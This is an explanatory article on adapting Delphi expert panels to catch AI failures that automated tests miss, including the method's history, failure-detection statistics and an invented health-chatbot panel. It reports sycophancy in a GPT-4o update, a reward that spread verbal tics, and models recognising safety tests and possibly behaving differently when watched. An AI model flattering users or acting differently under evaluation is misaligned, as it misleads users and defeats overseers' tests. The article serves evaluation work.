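# Structured expert feedback rounds for finding AI failures that automated evaluation misses

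## What are structured expert feedback rounds?

Structured expert feedback rounds, also called the Delphi method, are a way to get a judgement from a panel of experts without bringing them together. Each panellist answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator (the person or team who writes the questions and merges the answers) then sends everyone a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, without names, and the panellists answer again. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the result as a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer when all the answers are put in order).

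Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, devised the Delphi method in the early 1950s for military forecasting. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* counted 19,831 English-language journal articles on it across a sixty-year period, almost half of them from the 2010s. RAND still maintains a manual for it, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), which describes the method as an aid to policymakers who must decide with incomplete information.

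AI developers might also use the method. They test their models largely with software, and they want to know what the software misses, including faults in their training and test data. Whether a panel would find such faults is an open question. RAND designed the method for a rather different job, so its history bears on the answer.

### The first panel

In 1953 two RAND researchers, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, asked seven experts which American industries a Soviet planner should bomb and how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third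 to draw out each expert's reasoning.

The first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the last round, the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates had fallen from about 100:1 to about 3:1, according to RAND's Bernice Brown in *Delphi Process* (1968). Heise online gives a narrower final range of 167 to 360. The work stayed secret for roughly ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts. Dalkey never liked the name Delphi because he saw little that was oracular about the procedure.

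Structured feedback rounds are an alternative to meetings, where group discussion can distort people's judgement. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, identified three problems with pooling opinions face to face. The people who talk most sway the group, although how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves individual or group interests instead of addressing the problem, which Dalkey called noise. People also bend to the majority, and Dalkey cited experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch that showed how far group pressure can distort an individual's judgement. Brown added a fourth problem from earlier RAND work, which is that people hate to abandon an opinion they have already voiced in public.

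Four features of the method are meant to deal with these problems. The count comes from *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review by the psychologists Rowe and Wright that is a standard guide to the experiments. Dalkey counted three, treating iteration and feedback as one.

- Anonymity. Panellists reply by questionnaire, on paper or on screen, and nobody learns who gave which answer. A senior name or a loud voice carries no extra weight.
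- Iteration. The same questions come round again, so panellists can change their minds, and they can do it without losing face because nobody knows what they answered before.
- Controlled feedback. Between rounds the panellists see only what the facilitator chooses to pass on, such as medians, the spread of the answers and written reasons. This is the remedy for noise. It also gives the facilitator a good deal of power.
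- Statistical aggregation. The group's answer is the median or mean of the last round. Every panellist counts towards it, and since nobody has to sign a joint statement, considerable disagreement can survive to the end.

The remedy for conformity is only partial. Gordon and Helmer admitted in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) that a summary of the panel's opinions still exerts social pressure, though the pressure is milder and anonymous.

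### How the rounds run

The classical version starts with an open round, in which the facilitator names a topic and asks the panellists what matters about it. The facilitator then merges their replies into one list and turns it into a questionnaire. From the second round on, the panellists answer with numbers. From the third, they see the panel's median and quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers), and anyone whose answer lies outside the quartiles may have to explain it. The facilitator stops at stability, when answers no longer change between rounds. Answers can be stable even if the panellists disagree, and Rowe and Wright warn that holding extra rounds to force a consensus would be a mistake if panellists have solid grounds for differing.

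Gordon and Helmer's study is the best example of this process. They approached about 150 people and got replies from 82, across six panels. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs began with an open-ended request to list inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The facilitators combined and trimmed the replies into a list of 49 items.

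In the second round, each panellist estimated how likely each item was to arrive in each of several periods. The facilitators used these estimates to work out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance of arriving. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the panel fell between 1972 and 1988. The facilitators considered this close enough to declare a consensus, as they did for nine other items. In the third round, they invited anyone who strongly disagreed with a consensus to object. They also put 17 of the remaining 39 items back to the panel, some of them reworded, and asked people whose estimates were unusually early or late for their reasons. For one of these items, chemical control over hereditary defects, the median moved from 1993 to 2000 and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015. The literature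 calls this narrowing convergence, but it need not come from better reasoning. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the sharper wording of the questions contributed to it, and the membership of the panel had also changed between rounds.

Panellists can evaluate each other's written reasons over several rounds. In an example that Brown simplified from the same study, experts estimate the world's population in 2000. Those with low estimates cite birth control and rising prosperity, while those with high estimates cite medical advances and better distribution of food. The panellists receive these arguments with the third questionnaire and say which they find unconvincing and why. They receive the counter-arguments with the fourth, and only then settle on their final estimates. A panellist can thus learn of a consideration she had missed without finding out who raised it.

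A one-off survey may be anonymous and may end in a median, but it stops after the first round, so no respondent learns what the others noticed. A single pass of expert review is similar. Each reviewer writes a verdict and an editor or manager weighs them, but usually no reviewer has to address a flaw that another one found. A committee lets its members respond to each other, but it has all the problems on Dalkey's list.

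The nominal group technique is the method closest to Delphi. Members first write down their judgements alone, then discuss them face to face, then give final judgements alone. Rowe and Wright think the discussion may be the only substantive difference from Delphi. Spoken discussion lets people clarify what they meant, but it also brings back the influence of eloquent speakers.

### Some terms from AI testing

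Training data are the examples (text, images, recorded actions) from which a model learns. Evaluation data are the cases developers use to measure a model, typically questions with reference answers or labels. A wrong example in the training data may teach the model something false, while a wrong label in the evaluation data can make a model look better or worse than it is.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a model, dataset or test goes wrong. If forty questions in a medical test all rely on a guideline that doctors have since withdrawn, the test has one failure mode with forty instances. A tester who reports forty errors may therefore have found fewer failure modes than a tester who reports three.

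Automated evaluation is testing in which software or a model generates the cases, scores the outputs, or both. A language model that scores another model's outputs is called a model judge. The term red teaming comes from security, where testers think like attackers and try to break an organisation's defences. AI companies also use it more loosely for attempts to make a model produce harmful output. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) prefer to call this boundary testing or stress testing. Red teamers are often human experts, but they usually work by attacking the system, and red teaming does not require them to answer in anonymous rounds.

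### Listing failures and estimating them

An expert panel can list what might go wrong with a system, or it can estimate how likely or how serious a known problem is. Finding unknown failures in AI data requires listing, but RAND built the Delphi method mainly for estimating, and researchers have tested it almost entirely on estimating.

In the bomb study, the experts' numbers converged a great deal, but their choices of targets, which had no single scale, stayed quite distinct. Brown reports that the steel industry was the only target they all chose.

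Part of the reason is statistical. Dalkey justified the method by pointing out that the median of a set of guesses is always at least as close to the true value as half of the guesses are, which is true almost by definition. A list of failure modes has no median, so the closest equivalent is a consensus rule, which keeps an item only if agreement reaches a threshold such as 75%. Such a rule discards any failure mode that only one panellist named, unless the others come to agree in later rounds. Reducing the influence of outliers is much of the point in forecasting, but in a search for rare failures the outlier may be the only person who saw the problem.

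Pooling does help with lists, though more crudely. Dalkey observed that a group holds at least as much relevant information as any one of its members, and at least as much misinformation. If ten people list the problems with a dataset, their merged list will include everything on the best single list, but also everyone's mistakes. However, someone can often check a claim about a dataset by looking at the data, whereas nobody in 1964 could check a forecast about the year 2000.

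Near the start of their report, Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" breakthroughs and had to concentrate on events that could be extrapolated from the present. They wrote this even though their first round was open and its question expressly invited discontinuous advances. After the second round, the facilitators used their discretion to drop 22 of the 39 items without a consensus. Gordon and Helmer later thought they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions, and that they might then have kept items they had rejected early. This matters for anyone using the method to find rare failures, because these items were lost when the facilitators merged the experts' answers.

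A few early exercises aimed to produce lists. At the engineering company TRW, 27 technologists named technical events that might affect the company's product lines over the next twenty years. Each then edited the compiled entries in his own field. The final catalogue had about 400 events with predicted dates. Brown describes it as an information source for the company's planners and gives no measure of what it missed.

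The controlled experiments on Delphi don't show how well the method finds AI failures. In its large 1968 series, RAND asked students almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, because the answers were known numbers. Later experimenters mostly did the same. Rowe and Wright thought an open round would be valuable for letting panellists say which issues matter, but they found that empirical studies of Delphi invariably skip it and start from a questionnaire that the researchers wrote. Panellists would find AI failures in the open round, so the experiments' results on the accuracy of medians come from a different part of the method and are only indirect evidence for this use.

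Some critics would discount even the half that researchers did test. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He thought it might be useful only as an informal exercise for heuristic purposes. Drawing up a list of things to check is arguably such an exercise, as long as someone then checks them.

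### Proposals to use Delphi in AI safety

Two papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, propose using the method in AI safety work. No panel was run for either paper, so they provide no evidence that the method works.

Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and asked which would suit companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or beats people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). They sorted the techniques by stage and put Delphi under risk analysis, as a way to estimate how likely a risk is. For risk identification, in which a company works out what its risks are, they instead chose scenario analysis, risk taxonomies, and the fishbone method, in which people reason backwards from a bad outcome to its causes.

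They still strongly recommended Delphi, and suggested two uses. Before releasing a model, a company could ask a panel how likely the release was to provoke rivals into releasing similar models. Before training one, it could show experts the planned dataset, architecture and training process, and ask which dangerous capabilities might emerge. This second use is closer to listing, and would at least give the panel information about the training data. But the panel's task is still to forecast what the model will become, not to inspect the data for faults.

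They conceded substantial drawbacks. Expert forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, so companies should not take the results at face value. Outside experts often need proprietary information, but some will refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a company may withhold its most sensitive material even from those who sign. Hiring them can be expensive. The exercise can take from a couple of days to months, which is inconvenient for a company waiting to release a model.

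In the later proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wanted outsiders to be able to grade the policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and they suggested applying it through a survey, an audit with access to confidential information, or a Delphi study. In the Delphi version, experts grade a framework and give their reasons, receive the aggregated grades with anonymised summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may then revise their grades. They may repeat the cycle until they agree, but agreement is not required.

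Alaga and colleagues expected such studies to be slow and hard to schedule, and to have low response rates as a result. They also worried that participants would shift their grades towards those of "leading" experts instead of following the strongest arguments. Dalkey and Helmer used anonymity to remove this influence, but the workshop makes it possible again. Because participants judge privately before and after a live discussion, the design is closer to the nominal group technique than to the classical Delphi method.

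## Why can automated evaluation miss a failure?

Automated evaluation can miss a failure for three reasons. The failure may be too rare to appear in the test sample. It may appear, but the scorer (the software or model judge that marks each output as good or bad) may not catch it. Or it may occur only in situations that none of the tests create. Running more tests will find rare failures, but it helps less with a weak scorer and not at all with situations the tests leave out.

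A short formula shows how rarity and scoring combine. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of outputs, the scorer recognises it with probability s when it occurs, and the developer runs n independent tests. Each test then has a chance of ps of revealing the failure, and a chance of 1 − ps of not revealing it. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

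1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

### Failures too rare for the sample

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a run of 1,000 tests has only about a 9.5% chance of catching it, even with a perfect scorer (s = 1). For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 30,000 tests.

Many test sets are much smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, the one-in-10,000 failure would happen 100,000 times daily, even though a 1,000-query test would probably miss it.

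Random sampling can miss failures that occur only in rare situations, such as mental health emergencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.01% of messages (one in 10,000) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model mishandled one in ten of these, a figure chosen only for illustration, a tester would need to draw about 300,000 messages at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. OpenAI therefore also tests models on conversations it selected because they were likely to go wrong, including more than 1,000 about mental health. However, the error rate on these conversations doesn't show the error rate in ordinary use.

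The true failure rate can be above zero even if n tests produce no failures. In that case, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example above.

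The rule is common in medicine, where researchers apply it to side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that 3/n is an upper limit, and that treating it as the actual frequency can make a side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI, because 3/n assumes that the scorer recognises every failure. If it recognises only a fraction s of them, the limit is 3/(ns). For a scorer that recognises one failure in ten, a thousand tests with no detected failures are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

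None of this works if the developer doesn't publish n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which includes an audit of AI developers' reported results, points out that a "0%" published without n may not mean zero failures, since the developer may have rounded it.

The tests also have to be independent, and often they aren't. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each prompt three times on each model. In 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, there were no failures in any run. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times. So a developer who runs 1,000 prompts thirty times each gets 30,000 outputs but has tested only 1,000 prompts. If a failure depends on an unusual prompt, the repeats do little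 to help find it. Jones and colleagues allow for this by giving each query its own failure probability, which they use to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments.

Automated tests do well on common failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how strongly a run with no failures on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public safety benchmark) should favour a lower harm rate over one twice as high. Such a run favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

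### Failures the scorer does not recognise

If s falls from 1 to 0.1, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 failure rises from about 30,000 to about 300,000. That is a lot of tests, but software can often run them. If s is 0, the chance of missing the failure, (1 − ps)ⁿ, is 1 however many tests are run. The value of s also depends on the failure mode. The same scorer may catch nearly every arithmetic error but never flag outdated medical advice.

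In software engineering, a program's maintainers can check an automated grader's work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that gives AI models real problems from open-source projects and grades their fixes by running tests on the code. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the automated grader. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. METR adjusted this estimate for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted.

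Some rejections were about style, which the grader's tests don't measure. Others were for fixes that passed the grader but didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. The study is limited because its newest model dates from late 2025 and the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The maintainers also reviewed alone and only once, so the result is evidence for expert review in general but not for the Delphi method.

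A developer can try to raise s by making the scorer flag outputs more readily, but then it will also flag more outputs that are fine. The formula doesn't include these false alarms. Among 30,000 outputs, a one-in-10,000 failure should appear about three times. If the scorer wrongly flags just 1% of the good outputs, someone has to read about 300 false alarms to find the three failures. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

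### Situations that no test creates

In the formula, p is the failure's frequency in the tests, which may be quite different from its frequency in use. If the tests never create the situation in which the failure occurs, p is zero, and even a perfect scorer with unlimited outputs will miss the failure.

Automated evaluation can miss failures that appear only late in a long conversation. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks for generative AI consist of single questions and answers. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. The model might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned their intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A test that stops after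 the first reply would record only the correct answer. Once people had described this failure, software could test for it. Two months after acknowledging the problem, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same gap later appeared in tests for longer tasks. When staff began using a model designed to work on its own for long periods, they saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and then restored limited access. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

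A test can also cover the right topic and still differ from real use, because the model can tell it is a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model, when asked, identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9 to 100% of the time, but mistook real conversations for tests only 5.4% of the time. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer is measuring the wrong behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), whose research produced these figures, try to avoid this problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by having the new model write the next reply in old conversations from real users. This makes the tests more realistic, but it probably won't cover situations that arise only when a new model can do things earlier ones couldn't.

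### Where experts could help

Experts can review far fewer outputs than software can. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions. A panel that reads 2,000 random outputs and recognises every failure it sees has about an 18% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Software that recognises only one failure in ten has the same chance after 20,000 outputs, which it can score far more cheaply. So if a failure is hard to find only because it is rare, and the software can sometimes recognise it, the developer should run more automated tests instead of convening a panel.

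The case for experts is stronger when s is close to zero or when the tests leave something out. Experts may recognise a fault that the scorer misses, as the software maintainers did. They may also use their knowledge of a field to predict where a model is likely to go wrong, and look there. OpenAI had clinicians review more than 1,800 responses in its mental health work. If these had been replies to random messages, there would have been roughly an 84% chance that none of the messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. The review was useful only because the responses came from conversations about serious mental health situations.

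A deliberate search can quickly find failures that are rare in an ordinary test set. Ziegler and colleagues trained a filter to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. On an ordinary test set, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages. But contractors who were trying to write passages it would miss needed only about 20 minutes to produce one, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested changes of wording. After the filter was trained on passages like these, they still succeeded, in 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it. These results slightly exaggerate the contrast, because the contractors faced a more lenient setting of the filter than the one that produced the 2 misses. The contractors also weren't specialists, and they worked as red teamers rather than as a panel.

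Kaur makes a similar point with invented numbers. In the example, an attack draws harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts that produce no harmful output, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. Kaur adds that an attack that works equally well on safe and dangerous models is no evidence either way.

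Experts can also notice that something is wrong without being able to say what it is. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. In a Delphi panel, the facilitator could have asked these testers for their reasons and shown those reasons to the rest of the panel, which might have helped them identify the sycophancy, though nobody has tested this.

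### How the same gaps enter training

Developers use scorers to train models as well as to test them. A filter removes unwanted examples from the training data. A reward model learns from labelled examples to score outputs, and developers then train the main model to produce outputs that score highly. Both the filter and the reward model depend on what the labels mark.

A filter removes only the faulty examples it recognises. Suppose 1,000 of ten million training examples have some fault. A filter that recognises 10% of them removes about 100 and leaves 900. If the people who labelled the filter's own training examples never marked the fault, the filter will probably leave nearly all 1,000.

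A reward model can do more damage, because it can make a rare fault common. If the labels don't distinguish faulty answers from sound ones, the reward model has no basis for scoring the faulty ones lower, so training doesn't discourage them. If the fault tends to accompany something the labellers like, faulty answers score higher and the model learns to produce more of them. In the formula, p rises while s stays the same. If the developer then tests the model with a scorer built from the same labels, the test will have the same gap, and the score may even improve as the fault spreads.

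A thumbs-up doesn't record whether a user liked an answer because it was right or because it was flattering. This probably contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o. An update to the model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped make the model more agreeable, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A more harmless case is easier to trace because the fault involved single words. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, a style ChatGPT users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy style accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's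 responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to other styles, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced it.

The problem came to light through people's observations rather than a falling test score. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the model's responses asked to include them in the check. A simple word count then showed that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the model's launch. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but by then it had begun training GPT-5.5, and employees who tested that model noticed the goblins immediately.

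## How would a panel be run to find failures?

The panel only has to describe each suspected failure mode well enough for a developer to test it against the model or the data. Panelists don't have to agree that the failure is real, because the developer can check.

The protocol below keeps the usual Delphi rounds and adds steps before and after them. There seems to be no published trial of the whole sequence. Most guidance on the rounds comes from medicine and medical education, where panels usually choose what to measure or teach, so it is only indirect evidence about how to find AI failures.

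| Step | Published Delphi practice | Change for AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the material | Panellists mostly answer from their own knowledge | Panellists read random, high-risk and scorer-disputed cases |
| Recruit the panel | Researchers invite people with relevant expertise, sometimes including patients | None |
| Ask an open question | The classic first round | The question is about particular cases |
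| Merge the answers | Researchers combine duplicates | Lone reports always stay on the list |
| Rate each item | Panellists usually give one rating, for importance | They rate severity, plausibility and detectability separately |
| Return the ratings with anonymous reasons, then rate again | Standard | Ratings decide what the developer tests first, not what stays on the list |
| Stop at stability | One of several accepted stopping rules | None |
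| Test each reported mode | Researchers rarely do this | The developer replays conversations or searches the dataset |
| Use the confirmed modes | No equivalent | The developer writes test cases or corrects labels |

This invented example shows how the steps fit together, but its numbers are no guide to how many failures a real panel would find. A company runs a chatbot that answers patients' health questions. A panel of eight clinicians and four patient advocates reviews 240 transcripts and names 31 distinct failure modes. Fourteen of these are lone reports, meaning that only one panellist named them. The company then replays the conversations, with variations, and confirms 19 of the 31, including 6 of the 14 lone reports.

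### Choosing what the panel reads

The company picks 80 transcripts at random, 80 on high-risk topics such as chemotherapy and pregnancy, and 80 on which its automated scorers disagreed. The random ones may contain problems that nobody thought to look for. But 80 random transcripts have only about a 55% chance of including a failure that affects one conversation in a hundred, so the company also needs the other two groups.

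Disputed cases can expose faults in the scorer as well as the assistant. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares clinicians' and a model judge's views on whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete, and sorts their disagreements into nine categories. In one category, the judge misreads the question or misapplies its criteria, for example by penalising an answer that rightly refers the patient to a doctor.

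Some of the panel's material has to come from transcripts that every scorer passed. If no scorer recognises a failure, there is no dispute, so a sample of only disputed cases would leave out the failures for which the company most needs a panel. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used a similar split. Physicians reviewed 100 messages, half of which a language model had flagged as containing an error. The researchers had built their list of error types from a separate set of 1,000 messages, so they weren't testing it on the messages that had suggested it.

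Panellists also need to know what the assistant was supposed to do. *EduWild* (2026) examined 900 conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up, and paired each conversation with the teacher's instructions to the chatbot. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which presents a system for collecting users' experiences of chatbots, found that users described failures that were not always apparent from the transcripts alone, so the company should also attach any comments from the user. It should probably hide the automated score until after the first round, since a "pass" might discourage panellists from looking closely.

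Because 240 transcripts are too many for each panellist to read, the company gives each transcript to three of the twelve panellists, so each person reads 60. If a failure appears in only one transcript, at most three people had the chance to notice it, so a lone report doesn't mean the other nine rejected it.

In one of the high-risk transcripts, a man having chemotherapy mentions that he took paracetamol for aches two hours ago. Later he says he feels warm and his temperature is 37.4°C. The assistant replies that this is below 38°C, so he doesn't have a fever and can check again tomorrow. All the company's scorers pass the reply because it gives the right threshold. But paracetamol can hide a fever, and an infection during chemotherapy can quickly become life-threatening.

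### The open round

In *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*, Homberg (2026) recommends choosing panel members for their interest in the topic as well as their expertise, because this can reduce drop-out. Each relevant group should have at least two members on the panel, and preferably three. The people who run the study normally stay off the panel.

Many researchers skip the open first round and write the items themselves. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (MacFarlane and Zierhut, 2025) cites a review of nursing education research in which 48% of studies did this. It saves time, and Homberg adds that ready-made items keep panellists on topic, but MacFarlane and Zierhut warn that practitioners' own ideas are the most likely to be lost. When a panel is looking for unknown failures, an off-topic answer may be the most useful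 one.

Research on AI failures often starts from a list too. Only two of the 29 failure types in *EduWild* emerged from the conversations, and most of the rest came from earlier literature. This result doesn't show whether the literature already covered nearly everything or the researchers mainly noticed failures that were already on their list.

A list of known failure modes is more useful for checking coverage. For *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), experts worked separately through about 360 cases, with definitions of ten failure modes on the screen, to check whether the list covered the errors they saw. A company could do the same after the open round, since panellists who saw the list first might look mainly for those ten.

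The health assistant's panellists answer one main question about each transcript: "What here could leave the patient worse off, and why?" They can also say that a label looks wrong, or that something they can't name bothers them. The last option is for cases like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which some testers sensed but didn't identify.

A dermatologist and a physiotherapist read the chemotherapy transcript and report no problems. The third reader, a patient advocate who has had chemotherapy, points out that the patient's temperature looked normal because he had taken paracetamol two hours before.

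### Merging the answers

Twelve people will describe the same failure in different words, so the facilitator has to merge their answers. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) has examples of how to do this without losing much. It is a guide to choosing core outcome sets, the minimum results that every clinical trial for a given condition should report. In one study it describes, participants nominated more than 6,700 items, which the researchers "reduced only for redundancy". In another, two researchers grouped the answers separately and settled their differences with help from two colleagues. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, a Delphi study of digital mental health tools, two researchers separately coded open answers from 20 participants, then agreed on 64 items while a third oversaw the process.

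However, Williamson and colleagues also let researchers require that at least two people suggest a new item before it is added. This is reasonable for a core outcome set, which has to be short. AI researchers use a similar rule with less justification. *RankJudge* (2026) prompts a language model to look for types of failure missing from a list, but to "only propose changes supported by repeated evidence". This guards against invented categories, but it would also exclude a real failure that appeared only once.

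In the invented example, a two-person rule would remove all 14 failure modes that only one panellist reported. The company would avoid testing eight modes that it couldn't confirm, but it would miss six real ones, nearly a third of the 19 it confirmed. Agreement between panellists is still informative, because the company confirmed 13 of the 17 modes with more than one reporter (76%), compared with 6 of the 14 lone reports (43%). That is a reason to test the shared reports first, but not to delete the others.

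The facilitators also need a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same failure. A practical one is to merge them only if a single test could confirm both. One facilitator suggests merging the chemotherapy report with "forgets what the patient said earlier", which four people named. The other points out that the assistant might recall the paracetamol and still not take it into account when interpreting the temperature. They keep the report separate, as "treats a normal temperature as reassuring when a medicine may have lowered it", and the advocate confirms through an anonymous form that this is what she meant.

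### Rating, feedback and rating again

Delphi panels commonly rate importance on a scale from 1 to 9. For failure modes, a single number would combine things that the company needs to know separately. The health assistant's panel therefore gives three ratings:

- severity: how much harm the failure could do
- plausibility: how likely it is to happen in real use
- detectability: how likely the company's existing tests are to catch it

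If panellists give each failure a single score for importance, one that is grave but unlikely might get a middling score and end up far down the list. Separate ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection let the company start with failures that are severe and hard to detect, even if the panel doubts they happen often. Most clinicians won't know much about software tests, so the company has to describe its tests briefly and let panellists decline to rate how hard a failure is to detect. Some medical studies offer a similar "unable to score" option.

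Each item comes with an extract from the transcript, because most of the panel hasn't read it. In round two, the paracetamol failure gets median ratings of 6 for severity, 4 for plausibility and 2 for detectability. The facilitators return these ratings to the panel with everyone's reasons, which Homberg advises keeping close to the original wording. One nurse wrote that chemotherapy patients are told to take their temperature before taking paracetamol, so the problem should rarely arise. In round three, the advocate replies that she heard this once, on the day she started treatment, and forgot it. The medians rise to 8 for severity and 6 for plausibility, and detectability stays at 2.

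All 31 failure modes stay in both rounds, although this makes the questionnaire longer. Williamson and colleagues illustrate the danger of dropping items early with a hypothetical outcome that patients rate highly and other groups don't. If the researchers drop it after the first round, the other groups never see the patients' ratings, which might have changed their minds.

The panel stops when its ratings are stable, by a rule the company sets beforehand. MacFarlane and Zierhut give the example of an average rating that moves by no more than 0.2 points between rounds. This is strict for a panel of twelve, where one person changing a rating by three points moves the average by 0.25, so the company allows 0.5. After round three, 27 failure modes meet the rule. The facilitators send only the other four back for a short fourth round. One of these is the paracetamol failure, whose ratings remain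 stable. Stability can also be a sign of boredom. MacFarlane and Zierhut report that as rounds go on, panellists tend to lose interest and agree with the majority to end the study.

### Testing what the panel reports

Delphi studies usually end with the ratings, although MacFarlane and Zierhut think they benefit from follow-up research on whether the experts were right. Here the follow-up is essential, because the panel's judgment alone is not enough to put an item on the final list.

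For the paracetamol failure, the company writes 50 variations of the conversation, with different patients and different medicines that reduce fever. It also writes 50 matching conversations without the medicine. Two clinicians from outside the panel read the replies, because the company's automated scorers passed the original reply and would probably pass the new ones too. The assistant reassures the patient in 34 of the 50 conversations with the medicine and 36 of the 50 without it. It takes almost no account of the medicine, so the company confirms the failure.

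If none of the 50 replays had failed, the company should have marked the report "not confirmed" rather than "false". By the rule of three, no failures in 50 independent tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The same caution applies to the 12 modes that the company didn't confirm.

Replaying the model cannot confirm a fault in a dataset. If a panellist says that a reference answer relies on a withdrawn guideline, someone has to look up the guideline, then search the dataset for other answers that rely on it.

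The company keeps 30 of the 50 paracetamol conversations as permanent test cases and uses the other 20 to write training examples. It changes the label on the original transcript from safe to unsafe and searches its training data for similar answers with the same wrong label. It also gives its scorers a rule about medicines that reduce fever, so they can look for the failure in thousands of other conversations.

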